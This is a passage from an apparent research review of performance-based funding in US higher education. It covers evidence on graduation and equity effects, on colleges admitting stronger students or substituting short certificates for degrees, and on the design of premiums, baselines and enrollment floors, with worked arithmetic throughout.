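Ward and Ost (2021), in *The Effect of Large-scale Performance-Based Funding in Higher Education*, examined the same two states. They used both difference-in-differences and a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other states (say, half one state and a quarter each of two others) chosen to closely match the studied state's record before it adopted the policy. This mix is a more credible guide to how Ohio would have done without its formula than any single neighbor is. Ward and Ost found no evidence that either program improved key academic outcomes.

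An earlier test in Tennessee had the same result. After the state redesigned its old bonus program and raised the payments, its universities did not improve graduation or retention, according to The Century Foundation. After nearly a decade of performance-based funding, Pennsylvania's state-owned universities had not produced more bachelor's degrees than similar universities in surrounding states.

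### National estimates and reviews

National studies mostly agree. The political scientists Amanda Rutherford and Thomas Rabovsky, writing for LSE (2014), reported that performance-based funding was generally unrelated to graduation rates in 18 years of data. Each additional year of a policy was associated with a further decline of 0.016 percentage points. Over ten years that adds up to 0.16 points, or fewer than two students in a thousand, which is negligible even if the decline is real.

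Ortagus and colleagues had better data. They knew which policies states had funded and how much money was at stake, and they followed 552 four-year and 1,091 two-year institutions from 1997 to 2019. The presence of a funded policy had no significant effect on the number of bachelor's degrees, associate degrees or certificates earned by adult students or by Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

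Under high-stakes policies, with more than 10 percent of state funds at stake, however, bachelor's degrees for Black, Hispanic and Native American students fell by 13.5 to 16.3 percent after five or six years, while those for white students rose by 6.4 to 9.4 percent after three to five years. Because the researchers tested several groups, outcomes and delays, they set a stricter threshold to allow for results that would look significant by chance. *Incentivizing Equity* (2023) found a similar pattern in Ohio and Tennessee, with null or negative effects for minority students and null or positive effects for other students. The gap widened for bachelor's degrees in Ohio and for certificates in Tennessee.

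The newest national estimate covers only credentials in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), for which many states pay colleges extra. In *More STEM Credentials at What Cost*, Sultana (2026) tested whether 691 two-year colleges responded to these incentives. The total number of STEM awards did not change, but colleges moved from longer programs toward medium-length ones. The data end in 2020 and most of the incentives began after 2010, so the study may miss slow effects.

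Ortagus and other researchers synthesized more than 50 studies published between 1998 and 2020, and Inside Higher Ed summarized their findings as null or modest effects. Shin, Shim and colleagues (2023) reviewed 36 articles and concluded that performance-based funding had not been very successful at improving completion or equity. Most studies were inconclusive, and of the significant results, some were positive and others negative. Elizabeth Bell and colleagues published a meta-analysis, "When Intuition Misfires," in 2018. A companion article from Scholars Strategy Network, *Why Performance-Based Funding Fails to Improve College Graduation Rates*, recommends that states make college more affordable.

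Fifty studies provide less evidence than their number suggests, because so many of them examine the same few states. A peculiarity of Tennessee's data can appear in half a dozen papers. Counting null results also doesn't show how large an effect the studies could have missed. Slaughter and Ortagus still reach much the same conclusion in *Four Lessons on Using Outcomes-Based Funding to Improve College Completion Rates*, published in July 2025 by the research organization MDRC. They find that the formulas alone have done little or nothing for overall attainment. They add that the newest designs, such as the Texas formula for community colleges, differ enough from the old ones that past results may not predict their effects.

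### The favorable findings

A few studies did find more degrees. David Tandberg and Hillman, using data from 1990 to 2010, found that after about seven years states with performance-based funding produced about 0.05 standard deviations more bachelor's degrees than other states. If state totals typically differed from their average by 10,000 degrees (one standard deviation), the gain would be 500 degrees a year. The Century Foundation calls this small and slow compared with what other interventions achieve. That is fair, but 500 more graduates a year would be worth having if the policy costs little.

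The delay is also plausible, given how long degrees take. Shin and colleagues looked for it by testing whether programs that had lasted more than seven consecutive years did better, but most of the evaluations were still inconclusive. Long-running programs are also a selected group, since a state is more likely to keep a formula if its colleges are doing well.

Favero and Rutherford, in *Will the Tide Lift All Boats*, found that the more recent policies raised the average number of degrees but not graduation or retention rates. The number of degrees is roughly the number of students times the share who finish, so the increase may come from enrolling more students. A state might welcome that, but it was not the purpose of the formula. The benefits also went mainly to universities that were already well placed, and the gaps between universities widened.

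More specific incentives have a somewhat better record. Amy Li found that four-year universities awarded more STEM degrees where the funding formula rewarded those degrees. Ortagus and colleagues' national study found that extra payments for adult graduates were associated with about 9 percent more bachelor's degrees for adults after five years. They call their findings on adults exploratory because federal data on adult graduates start only in 2012. Shin and colleagues found more positive results at two-year colleges than at four-year ones.

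Interviews also provide some favorable evidence. *Implementing Performance Funding in Three Leading States* (2014), which draws on interviews at 18 colleges in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee, reports that performance funding led colleges to change remedial teaching, transfer arrangements and advising, as states wanted. Paying for credit-hour milestones also gives colleges a reason to find out where students get stuck, and advocates hoped that colleges would use such data to help struggling students early. But administrators who have just reorganized advising are likely to think well of it, and colleges elsewhere were reforming advising too, so the interviews can't show whether more students graduated as a result.

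Defenders also argue that legislators may give colleges more money if they can see what it buys. Slaughter and Ortagus point to Texas, which tied a 23 percent increase in community college funding to its new formula, and cite some evidence that performance-based funding has raised appropriations for community colleges, though not for universities. They also note that a formula costs little to run once it is established. On this view, the policy may be justified even if it has little or no effect on graduation.

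### Why the effects are small

Low stakes, which many supporters blame for the policy's weak effects, can be only part of the explanation. In half of the states with performance-based funding in 2020, less than 10 percent of state funds depended on results, and it would be surprising if so little money had changed much. But low stakes can't explain the weak effects in Ohio and Tennessee, where about a quarter of all college revenue depended on results. If weak incentives were the whole problem, stronger ones should also have raised completion for students generally, but in the national data they coincided with gains for some students and losses for others.

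However, the change in incentives may have been smaller for many colleges than the stakes suggest. Slaughter and Ortagus point out that enrollment funding already rewards a college for keeping its students. If public money follows enrollment, a university that loses a student halfway through a four-year degree loses about $39,000 at 2025 national averages, minus whatever it saves on teaching, unless it finds a replacement. Under a results formula, the university still loses the tuition, but the state pays for milestones and degrees instead of attendance.

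Colleges may also lack the money or the knowledge to respond. The Century Foundation argues that pay for performance works for jobs such as installing windshields, where workers control the work and know how to do it, but not in colleges, where dozens of people affect whether a student graduates and nobody is sure which of them made the difference. It adds that colleges have raised completions when they received more resources, even without a performance incentive. Christopher Birdsall's *Performance Management in Public Higher Education* fits this explanation, since it found gains in graduation rates at universities that depended less on state money.

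The universities with the least state money to lose improved, which counts against the view that stronger financial pressure produces better performance. But universities with other income often also have many applicants, and they can raise their graduation rates by choosing among them. Other income doesn't explain the better results at two-year colleges well either, because those colleges are generally poorer.

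A college also has to satisfy many principals. Students want particular courses, accreditors want qualified faculty, and donors and local employers have their own priorities. Li (2017), in *Assessing the Underpinnings of Performance Funding 2.0*, studied universities in Ohio and Pennsylvania and found that faculty were aware of the emphasis on completion. But these universities got most of their revenue from tuition, so enrollment still mattered a great deal to them.

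In other places, the message that completion matters seems not to have spread beyond senior administrators. *Performance Funding on the Ground* (2017) contrasts these administrators, who know the policy well, with middle managers and faculty. Ortagus and colleagues cite an earlier study in which faculty leaders described a clear disconnect between the funding formula and teaching. Even professors who hear the message have no new incentive to act on it if their salary, class size and teaching load stay the same. This is probably part of the explanation nearly everywhere, because states pay colleges and very few colleges pass the money on to faculty.

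Strong incentives might reduce effort. The Century Foundation cites two decades of research in which high-stakes pressure from outside weakened public employees' own motivation. In the two-task model of a college, staff would then become less interested in the work as the payment rises, and the state would lose some of the effort it had been getting without paying for it. None of the studies of college funding measures this directly.

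Some performance-based funding policies have existed mostly on paper. *Policy as Potemkin Village* (Orphan and Laderman, 2024) found that Colorado's regional public universities did not respond to performance-based funding. Under an earlier Colorado law, from 2004, colleges signed performance contracts with the state, but according to the Center for American Progress they had no incentive to meet the goals once they had signed, and oversight was minimal. Colorado is one of two states that account for most of the recent national growth in performance-based funding, so the growth in dollars may overstate the growth in incentives.

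These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably apply in different states. Policies that existed only on paper and low stakes can explain average effects near zero across the country, but not the results in Ohio and Tennessee. Overlapping incentives, limited knowledge of how to improve and the distance between the state's payment and the classroom are more plausible explanations there.

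### Who gained and who lost money

A formula can move money between colleges even if it doesn't change the number of degrees. Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Impacts of Performance-Based Funding on Institutional Resources in Higher Education*, followed state appropriations from 1997 to 2019. Adopting a formula of any kind had no significant effect on state funding for four-year institutions overall, but high-stakes formulas reduced it at colleges that serve many minority students, including historically Black colleges.

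| Colleges under high-stakes formulas | Change in state funding per full-time-equivalent student |
|---|---|
| Four-year historically Black colleges | −$2,215 |
| Four-year colleges with an above-average share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students | −$905 |
| Two-year historically Black colleges | −$1,288 |
| Two-year colleges with an above-average share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students | −$568 |

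Total state funding for the four-year historically Black colleges fell by 23.5 percent. In fiscal 2019, for example, the University of Florida received $57.6 million in new performance money and Florida State $51.6 million, while Florida A&M, a historically Black university, received none.

Low-stakes formulas were associated with gains at community colleges of 8.9 percent in total state funding and $385 per student. The gains were larger at colleges with fewer minority or low-income students. At the two-year level, premiums for the success of minority students brought minority-serving colleges about $399 more per student. These premiums made no significant difference at four-year institutions, and premiums for low-income students made no significant difference at either level.

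The high-stakes figures deserve more caution than the rest because they still depend on the older equation. The researchers used the repaired method only to test whether adopting any formula mattered. The figures for historically Black colleges also come from a small group of institutions.

Performance-based funding is meant to move money toward colleges with better results, which makes sense if results reflect how well a college teaches. But if they mostly reflect which students enroll, the formula takes money from the colleges whose students need the most help and leaves them less able to improve. Hagood (2017) found that colleges likely to gain money under performance-based funding were no more likely to increase the number of bachelor's degrees they awarded.

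### How a null total can hide side effects

A funding formula can change which students graduate without changing how many do, so a steady total doesn't show that colleges ignored the formula or that it was too weak to do harm. For example, a university might award 1,000 bachelor's degrees a year, 350 to Black, Hispanic and Native American students and 650 to white students. Five years after the formula is adopted, the first number might be 15 percent lower than it would have been otherwise and the second 8 percent higher, changes within the ranges that Ortagus and colleagues estimated for high-stakes formulas. The university would then award about 298 and 702 degrees, still 1,000 in total, and a study of totals would find no effect.

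A study can also miss a response if it ends too soon. A change in admissions takes about four years to affect the count of bachelor's degrees, so a study that ends three years after adoption could find a change in who is admitted but none in who graduates.

A degree count also does not measure what graduates learned. A college that loses funding, cuts its tutors and makes its exams easier may graduate as many students as before.

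Finally, a college may raise its graduation rate without increasing the number of graduates statewide. Suppose a university turns away 100 applicants who seem unlikely to finish and admits 100 stronger ones who would otherwise have gone to a nearby college. The rejected applicants enroll at the nearby college instead. The university's graduation rate rises and the other college's falls, but if each student's chance of finishing is the same at both, the state has as many graduates as before.

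## Preventing gains from choosing easier students

A college can report more graduates by admitting stronger applicants, without teaching anyone better. Suppose it has 1,000 places and gives 600 to stronger applicants, who each have a 70 percent chance of graduating, and 400 to weaker applicants, who each have a 35 percent chance. On average, 420 of the stronger students and 140 of the weaker ones graduate, for a total of 560.

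The next year the college rejects 200 of the weaker applicants and admits 200 more of the stronger ones instead. The expected number of graduates is now (800 × 0.7) + (200 × 0.35), or 630, an eighth more than before, though no student's chance of graduating has changed. The swap is also easier than improving teaching, since an admissions office can make it in a single season, while better teaching takes years and the cooperation of the faculty.

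### Rates and counts

Suppose instead that the college rejects the 200 weaker applicants and finds nobody to replace them. It then has 800 students and 490 graduates. That is 70 fewer graduates than before, but the graduation rate has risen from 56 to just over 61 percent. If the college rejected all 400 weaker applicants, its rate would reach 70 percent, but it would produce 140 fewer graduates than at the start.

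A formula that pays for the graduation rate therefore rewards a college for rejecting weaker applicants, even if their seats stay empty. If the formula instead pays for the number of graduates, a college gains from rejecting a weaker applicant only when places are scarce and a stronger applicant takes the seat. At $10,000 per degree, each weaker student brings in $3,500 on average, plus tuition, and the college loses that money by rejecting the student.

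However, a college with open seats may still be short of money. An interviewee at an Indiana university told Lahr and colleagues that less-prepared students need extra resources, and that the university could use those resources elsewhere if it enrolled fewer such students. If a weaker student costs more to support than the college can expect to earn from that student, the college gains financially by excluding the student, even when funding is based on a count.

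Funding formulas often reward both the number of degrees and the graduation rate. Tennessee's universities, for example, earn points for degrees and for their six-year graduation rate. Administrators may also focus on rates even when the formula doesn't pay for them. Ohio paid its universities for completed courses and degrees, but several administrators there talked to Lahr and colleagues about the graduation rate. One expected a chain of effects, "like a little domino," in which better-prepared freshmen would complete more courses, stay longer and graduate more often.

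### What happened to admissions

Denisa Gándara and Amanda Rutherford looked for signs that universities were choosing easier students, using data on 587 public four-year universities from 2001 to 2014. Universities under performance-based funding had acceptance rates about 2.2 percentage points lower than comparable universities. Their entering students' 25th-percentile SAT score was about 9 points higher on the 1,600-point scale. Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues (2021) note in *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* that the universities also enrolled fewer students whose parents had not attended college, and that admission rates fell mainly under base funding.

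These changes are small. Universities in the study typically differed from the average by about 100 points on the same SAT measure, so 9 points is a slight move up the ranking. The effects also faded, and at the estimated pace the drop in admission rates would disappear after about six years. Admission rates fell because the universities attracted more applicants and admitted about as many as before, but the extra applicants still gave them more people to choose from.

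Gándara and Rutherford had doubts about the parallel-trends assumption, especially for admission rates. Black and Hispanic enrollment was already declining before the formulas began, so part of the apparent effect on enrollment may be an older trend.

Studies of Indiana found a similar pattern. Gándara and Rutherford, in *Mitigating unintended impacts?*, describe work by Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus, who compared Indiana's public universities with private ones in the state and with nearby universities that had no performance funding. The public universities accepted a smaller share of applicants, enrolled students with higher ACT scores and took in fewer minority students. Birdsall also found that admissions tightened in Indiana. But Indiana tied only 6 percent of base state funding to results, so either universities will change their admissions for very little money, or the formula added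 to other reasons Indiana's universities had to become more selective.

Other national studies found less. *Do Performance-Based Funding Policies Affect Underrepresented Student Enrollment?* (Kelchen, 2018) found little evidence that the formulas as a whole changed how many low-income, minority or adult students enrolled at four-year colleges. An earlier study by Kelchen and Stedrak examined the money colleges receive from Pell Grants, the main federal grant for low-income students. Four-year colleges under performance-based funding received about $30 less of it per full-time student, or roughly 2 percent, according to NASFAA's *Performance-Based Funding May Harm Low-Income Students*. Kelchen and Stedrak thought this might reflect the colleges' enrollment policies or where students preferred to go.

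Rosinger and colleagues tested whether higher stakes led to more selective admission. They followed 581 public universities from 1997 to 2019, again using 10 percent of state funds as the cutoff for high-stakes formulas. In their 2021 working version, high-stakes formulas were associated with a rise of about 16 points in the 25th-percentile SAT score, but the estimate was no longer significant by their threshold once they controlled for other differences between colleges and states. The rise was clearest at moderately selective universities. This is plausible because open-access universities have few applicants to choose among, and highly selective ones were already choosing strong students. Admission rates did not change significantly.

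The published version, *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* (2023), is more cautious. It reports only suggestive evidence that minority enrollment falls as the stakes rise, and it warns of wide confidence intervals and unconvincing trends before adoption. According to Higher Ed Dive, minority enrollment fell only at moderately selective colleges, and the formulas did not significantly affect enrollment among Pell recipients, adults or first-generation students.

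These studies suggest that some universities became slightly more selective, most likely those with room to do so and a meaningful share of their budget at stake. They don't support the claim that performance-based funding shut large numbers of disadvantaged students out of public universities.

### Inside 18 colleges

The interviews by Lahr and colleagues show how colleges went about choosing easier students. The team chose three community colleges and three universities in each of three states. The institutions differed in how well they could be expected to respond to a funding formula, given their revenue, their skill with data and how many at-risk students they enrolled. Between August 2012 and April 2014, the team interviewed 222 officials by telephone, including presidents, vice presidents, deans and department chairs, and promised them confidentiality. Two researchers separately classified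 each reported side effect as "observed" if it had happened or the college had taken concrete steps toward it, and as "potential" if the speaker only thought it might happen.

Sixty-eight people mentioned tighter admission, but only 27 reported observing it. Of those 27, 13 came from one Indiana university, where the team interviewed 14 people, and another 10 came from two universities in Ohio. The 13 Indiana accounts are good evidence that admission requirements rose at that university, but together they count as only one case of tighter admission.

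Most of the observed changes raised the required test scores or grades, or reduced conditional admissions, which let in students who had missed the ordinary requirements. At one Indiana university these students had to pass a test, and at another they had to attend regular advising sessions and reach a certain grade average by the end of their second year. Several people said their universities had cut these admissions sharply.

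Community colleges traditionally accept anyone with a high school diploma, so they can't easily raise requirements. Of the 24 reports from that sector, 23 were about things that might happen, and the other came from the central office of Indiana's community college system. But an open-door college can still discourage applicants. One senior administrator explained that staff spend a lot of time reminding applicants of deadlines, paperwork and tests. If the college did less of this, some less-prepared applicants would never make it into a class. The change would not appear in admission rates, because the college would not have rejected anyone.

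Colleges can also use their own scholarships to choose students. One Ohio community college had guaranteed that a federal grant or its own scholarship would cover tuition for any graduate of a local high school. A committee there was working on changes to the scholarship that would favor students likely to finish their programs.

One interviewee said that ending conditional admission had "dramatically reduced" the number of African American students at an Indiana university. Lahr and colleagues didn't have the university's own data, so they checked federal figures. Between 2010 and 2012, the African American share of enrollment there rose 0.5 percent. At the other universities in the study, the changes ranged from a fall of 1.3 percent to a rise of 1 percent.

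The federal figures are a good reason to doubt the word "dramatically," but they aren't conclusive. The interviewee was talking about the number of African American students, while the federal check used their share of enrollment. If a university shrinks from 10,000 students to 8,000 while its African American enrollment falls from 1,000 to 840, that share rises from 10 to 10.5 percent. The same interviewee did say that the university had "lost a lot of students." The federal data also ended in 2012, so they can't show any later effects.

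### Why Tennessee had so few reports

Lahr and colleagues interviewed about the same number of people in each state, but the number who mentioned tighter admission was very different.

| | People interviewed | Observed | Potential | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 71 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Ohio | 79 | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Tennessee | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The share of funding at stake can't explain this. Tennessee tied about four fifths of its base funding to results and had almost no reports, while Indiana tied 6 percent to results and had 26.

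Lahr and colleagues suggest that Tennessee had more time to fix problems and that its colleges had grown used to performance funding over three decades. If experience had made colleges comfortable with the formula, complaints of every kind should have been rarer in Tennessee than in Indiana. But people in Tennessee gave 50 reports of side effects of all kinds, nearly as many as the 57 in Indiana, and they mentioned weaker academic standards about as often.

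Timing probably explains part of Ohio's total of 39 reports. The state was revising its formula during the interviews, and the share of community colleges' state funding that depended on results was due to rise from 10 percent to 100 percent within two years. Community colleges produced 18 of the reports, all about what might happen. Timing doesn't explain the 11 reports of effects already observed, which came from universities.

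Tennessee's stated goal may have mattered too. One faculty member there said that professors asked how to improve results usually propose tougher entry requirements, but that this conflicts with the state's demand for more graduates. Paying for the number of graduates should discourage selectivity in this way, but this is only one person's account, and Ohio also paid for counts.

A simpler explanation is chance. The team studied only three universities in each state, and three universities accounted for 23 of the 27 observed reports. One university that had decided to become selective accounts for almost all of Indiana's lead over Tennessee. If the team had chosen a different university in Indiana, or one with the same goal in Tennessee, the two states might have looked much alike. Tennessee's low total is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the state's formula prevented selective admission.

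### How large a premium has to be

The most common safeguard is a premium for students the state considers less likely to finish. Tennessee's premium was originally 40 percent, so a university earned 1.4 points instead of 1 for each result achieved by an adult or low-income student.

Suppose that all the weaker applicants in the example qualify for this premium and none of the stronger ones do. A weaker applicant is then worth 0.35 × 1.4, or 0.49 expected points, against 0.70 for a stronger one. The college still gains by swapping them. Tennessee's later premium of 80 percent raises the weaker applicant's value to 0.63, which is still not enough. Only a premium of 100 percent makes the two applicants equally valuable. In general, the premium that breaks even is

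premium = (stronger applicant's chance ÷ weaker applicant's chance) − 1

A 40 percent premium is enough if the weaker applicant has a 50 percent chance, but the premium has to be 250 percent if the chance is 20 percent. A state that sets one premium for every low-income student will overpay for some and still leave colleges with a reason to reject others.

A premium for low-income graduates gives a college a stronger reason to recruit low-income students in general, but also a stronger reason to choose those most likely to graduate. Suppose one low-income applicant has a 60 percent chance of graduating and another has a 20 percent chance. Without a premium, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.2 points, a gap of 0.4. A 100 percent premium doubles both values, which widens the gap to 0.8.

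Payments for other results can outweigh a premium for low-income graduates. In *New Research on Equity Provisions in State Performance Funding Policies*, Kelchen reports that Indiana colleges received $6,000 for each low-income student who completed a bachelor's degree and $23,000 for each student of any income who finished one in four years. Suppose a low-income applicant has a 35 percent chance of graduating eventually and a 20 percent chance of doing so on time. The expected payment is (0.35 × $6,000) + (0.20 × $23,000), or $6,700. For a better-off applicant with a 50 percent chance of finishing on time, it is $11,500. Kelchen thinks the $6,000 gives colleges an incentive to change how they recruit and admit students. It does, but in this example the on-time payment gives them a larger incentive to choose the better-off applicant.

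Administrators' comments are consistent with the arithmetic. Gándara and Rutherford cite interviews in which some Tennessee officials said the 40 percent premium was too small to make adult and low-income students a priority. Lahr and colleagues report that Tennessee's premiums changed a college's allocation by about 4 percent on average and at most 12 percent. Senior administrators at several colleges, including some in Tennessee, told them that the premiums had little effect on what they did. One at an Indiana university that had gained from a premium said, "Those are our students anyway."

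That university didn't need to change, and the state may not have wanted it to. Gándara and Rutherford point out that some states add premiums to protect colleges that would otherwise lose money under the formula, or to win their support for it. A premium can achieve either aim without changing whom a college admits.

### Whether premiums worked

In *Mitigating unintended impacts?*, Gándara and Rutherford compared 187 universities whose formulas had premiums at some point between 1993 and 2014 with 64 whose formulas never did. Premiums made no immediate difference to admission rates. But where states paid premiums for minority students, the 25th-percentile SAT score was about 10 points lower than under formulas without premiums. That would roughly cancel the 9-point rise they found for performance-based funding overall.

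The effects on enrollment varied by group. Hispanic enrollment grew by nearly 2 percent for each year that a state had premiums for both minority and low-income students. With a premium for low-income students, the share of students who had ever received a Pell Grant rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year. But universities with that premium enrolled about 8 percent fewer Black students than universities under formulas without one. Gándara and Rutherford suggest that universities may have earned their premiums by recruiting other low-income or minority students.

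Kelchen found almost the reverse. According to Rosinger and colleagues' summary of that study, premiums raised the share of Black students but had no effect on other minority groups or on Pell recipients. The difference may come partly from the comparison groups. Gándara and Rutherford looked only at universities under performance-based funding, while Kelchen compared universities that had premiums with two separate groups, those whose formulas had no premiums and those that had no formula. Both studies are careful and cover much the same policies, but they disagree about the sign of an effect, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

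The later evidence is less favorable to premiums. Rosinger and colleagues found that premiums did not raise enrollment among the students they were meant for, and they conclude in the published version that premiums may not be enough. In a brief on their national study, Ortagus and colleagues report that premiums for minority students had no effect on the number of degrees those students earned. Premiums for adults did increase the number of associate degrees adults earned, at least at community colleges.

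These studies mostly record whether a premium existed, not how large it was, so they can't distinguish a 10 percent premium, which by the arithmetic would probably do little, from a 100 percent premium, which might do a great deal. The null results are fair evidence about the premiums states have used, most of which were also quite new when the data ended. They don't show whether a much larger premium would work.

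### Baselines and floors

Another approach is to pay a college for doing better than its students' backgrounds would predict. In the example, the state would expect 560 graduates from the original class and 630 after the swap. The college graduates exactly that many in each case, so it earns nothing extra for changing which students it admits. If better advising raised the weaker students' chance of graduating from 35 to 45 percent, the original class would produce 600 graduates, and the college would be paid for the additional 40.

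Such a baseline adjustment addresses an old complaint about systems that reward schools for results. *Will the Tide Lift All Boats* quotes the education researcher Linda Darling-Hammond, who argued in 1994 that these systems confuse the quality of a school with the needs of its students and discourage good schools from taking students who need more help.

A state could also set an enrollment floor, a minimum number of places for weaker applicants. The table shows how many points the college would earn under each rule for the swap and for the better advising.

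| Rule | Swapping 200 students | Better advising |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count of graduates | +70 | +40 |
| Count with a 40 percent premium | +42 | +56 |
| Count with a 100 percent premium | 0 | +80 |
| Graduates above the predicted number | 0 | +40 |
| Improvement on the college's own past | +70 | +40 |
| Count with a floor of 400 weaker students | not allowed | +40 |

Even a 40 percent premium makes advising worth more in funding than swapping in easier students. The college may still prefer the swap, because advisers cost money and changing which students it admits costs very little.

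Lahr and colleagues recommend comparing a college with its own past, which Washington State has tried. This is fairer to a college that has always enrolled weaker students, because it no longer has to match a selective university's results. But a college can still appear to improve by replacing weaker students with stronger ones, so the state has to update its prediction of the college's results whenever the student body changes. Lahr and colleagues also propose comparing colleges with their peers. The state would then have to update the peer groups, because a college that becomes more selective no longer belongs with its old peers.

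How well a baseline works depends on the information used to set it. If the state predicts graduation from family income alone, a college can choose low-income applicants with excellent grades and beat the prediction without helping anyone. Adding grades and test scores to the prediction leaves less room for this, but colleges can still select students using essays and recommendations that the state never sees. Baselines also raise a moral objection. If colleges have served low-income students badly in the past, a prediction based on past results sets a low target and rewards colleges for barely exceeding it.

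A floor on low-income enrollment is easier to understand and check than a statistical model, and harder for a college to dispute. But it doesn't cover what happens to students after they enroll, so a college could meet the floor and then neglect those students. It could also meet the floor by choosing the strongest low-income applicants. None of the studies described here tested a floor, so the argument for one is based only on reasoning.

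A state could combine these safeguards, using a baseline to remove most of the gain from choosing easier students and a floor to catch colleges that still exclude harder ones, perhaps for the prestige of being selective. Premiums are most useful where the state wants colleges to compete for a particular group and will pay enough to make them do so.

### The case for tighter admission

Many people inside the colleges thought it was right to raise admission requirements. A faculty member at an Indiana university told Lahr and colleagues that the university had been admitting many students who "probably shouldn't have been in college" yet and should have done remedial work at a community college first. A senior administrator said the change "had to happen." People at universities with more resources generally welcomed greater selectivity, while those at poorer universities in Indiana and Ohio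 worried about abandoning the students they had traditionally served.

The defenders have a serious point, because a student who drops out may leave with debt and without the earnings to help repay it, and a college paid by enrollment had little reason to care. A university does not help an applicant by accepting tuition when it knows that person will almost certainly fail.

The strength of the argument depends on the student's chance of graduating. Suppose a degree is worth $200,000 over a career, and enrolling but not graduating leaves a student $30,000 worse off than never enrolling. An applicant with a 35 percent chance of graduating then gains about $50,000 on average by enrolling. Only applicants with less than about a 13 percent chance would be better off not enrolling. Some of them might do even better by starting at a community college, but that depends on whether they would finish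 there or later transfer. Lahr and colleagues cite a federal estimate that only 14 percent of community college students complete a certificate or associate degree within three years.

This argument supports a minimum standard for admission, but the formula rewards choosing the applicants most likely to graduate. A university with scarce places gains by choosing an applicant with a 70 percent chance of graduating over one with a 35 percent chance, even if the rejected applicant has nowhere better to go. It would also gain by rejecting an applicant with a 60 percent chance. To find out whether tighter admission spared students from failure or merely kept them out of the university's figures, a state would have to track how many rejected applicants graduated elsewhere.

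## Preventing the replacement of degrees by shorter credentials

A community college can also raise its count through credential substitution, which means awarding shorter credentials in place of degrees. An associate degree takes about 60 credits, or two years of full-time study, while many certificates take less than a year. Suppose a state gives a 15-credit certificate half the weight of an associate degree. The college then receives half the funding for teaching a quarter of the credits. If a degree brings in $4,000 and a certificate $2,000, the college receives $8,000 for teaching 60 credits as four certificates, compared with $4,000 for one degree.

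The true gap is probably wider, because a larger share of students finish short programs. Suppose 100 students start the degree, 30 finish, and 70 leave after an average of 30 credits. The college teaches 3,900 credits and earns $120,000, or about $31 per credit. If 80 of 100 students finish the certificate and the others leave after 5 credits, the college teaches 1,300 credits and earns $160,000, or about $123 per credit, four times as much as for the degree.

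Li and Kennedy (2018), in *Performance Funding Policy Effects on Community College Outcomes*, list several ways to award more certificates. A college can open new certificate programs and steer students into them. It can also build a certificate into an associate degree, or award one automatically when a student has enough credits. An automatic award needn't change anyone's education, and it gives students who leave early something to show an employer. Steering is more worrying because a student who would have earned a degree may stop at a certificate, and the number of certificates doesn't distinguish steering from automatic awards.

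### The evidence from 751 colleges

Li and Kennedy used difference-in-differences to test whether performance-based funding changed what 751 two-year colleges awarded between 1990 and 2013. In that period, all but three of the states with such a policy paid as much for a certificate as for an associate degree. On average, the policy had no significant effect on the number of short certificates (less than a year), medium-length certificates (one to two years) or associate degrees awarded. But the estimated average effect on short certificates is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 29 percent fall to a 44 percent rise, so the study could easily have missed a real increase.

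They then separated the policies by type, and the results differed. The table gives changes in the logarithm of the number awarded, with standard errors in parentheses.

| State funding tied to results | Short certificates | Associate degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5%, bonus only | −0.006 (0.211) | −0.019 (0.017) |
| Under 5%, in the base | −0.059 (0.232) | 0.028 (0.047) |
| 5% to 24.9%, in the base | 0.536 (0.292), or +71% | −0.084 (0.068), or −8% |
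| 25% or more, in the base | 0.315 (0.138), or +37% | −0.195 (0.039), or −18% |

The 71 percent rise is the most striking figure but also the least certain. Its 95 percent interval, which extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from −0.036 to 1.108, or from a 4 percent fall to a 203 percent rise. The published table marks the result as significant at the 5 percent level, but it isn't, because the interval includes zero. The interval for the 37 percent rise runs from 5 to 80 percent, and the interval for the 18 percent fall in associate degrees runs from an 11 percent fall to a 24 percent fall. Medium-length certificates showed no significant average change under any type of policy.

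Policies with higher stakes also differed in other ways. For example, they all had measures for underrepresented students, and they set different measures for colleges with different missions. Li and Kennedy acknowledge that they can't tell which feature mattered.

### Ohio's part in the result

The bottom row of the table describes only Ohio. Li, Kennedy and Sebastian explain in *Policy Design Matters*, a brief on the same study, that Ohio was the only state in the study that tied 25 percent or more of its funding to results. Tennessee did too, but the study excluded it because it had performance-based funding throughout the period. With one state, the estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed in Ohio at the time, and the usual standard errors are much too small. The row above is not much broader. It includes Arkansas, Indiana and Nevada, and Nevada adopted its policy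 in the last year of the data.

The average Ohio college also doesn't seem to have been trying to raise its count of credentials. The brief estimates that it awarded 52 more short certificates and 96 fewer associate degrees a year. Even if a certificate counted as much as a degree, its count would have fallen by 44 a year.

Ohio's colleges may not have earned anything for short certificates. Research for Action's *Measuring the Effects of Outcomes-Based Funding on Certificate Production* (2019) reports that in 2018 Ohio paid only for certificates of at least 30 credits, which take about a year. The rule may have been different in the years Li and Kennedy studied, but if it was the same, the colleges had no direct reason to award more short certificates. Inside Higher Ed reported that the study of Ohio and Tennessee by Hillman, Hicklin Fryar and Crespín-Trujillo found a rise in certificates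 only in Tennessee.

### Washington's points for early progress

Washington State's Student Achievement Initiative, which began in 2007, paid community and technical colleges for progress as well as completion. A college earned points when students improved their basic skills, passed college-level mathematics, reached 15 and then 30 quarter credits (equal to 10 and 20 semester credits), or completed a credential. Many short certificate programs take only 15 quarter credits, so a college could earn points by expanding them.

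Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar (2015), in *Evaluating the Impacts of “New” Performance Funding in Higher Education*, compared Washington's 31 colleges with three groups of colleges in states without performance funding, using data from 2002 to 2012. They found little change in retention or associate degrees. Short certificates rose by 2.40 per 100 full-time-equivalent students (standard error 0.91) relative to 176 colleges in western states, and by 1.52 (0.65) relative to 64 colleges with similar earlier results. Washington's colleges averaged 7.8 short certificates per 100 students over the period, so either increase would be substantial. Longer certificates fell, as one would expect if colleges were replacing them with shorter ones.

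But the rise was only 0.17 (0.84) relative to 18 colleges in neighboring states. That estimate is too imprecise to contradict the other two, but it doesn't support them either. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of certificates, none of the three average effects was significant.

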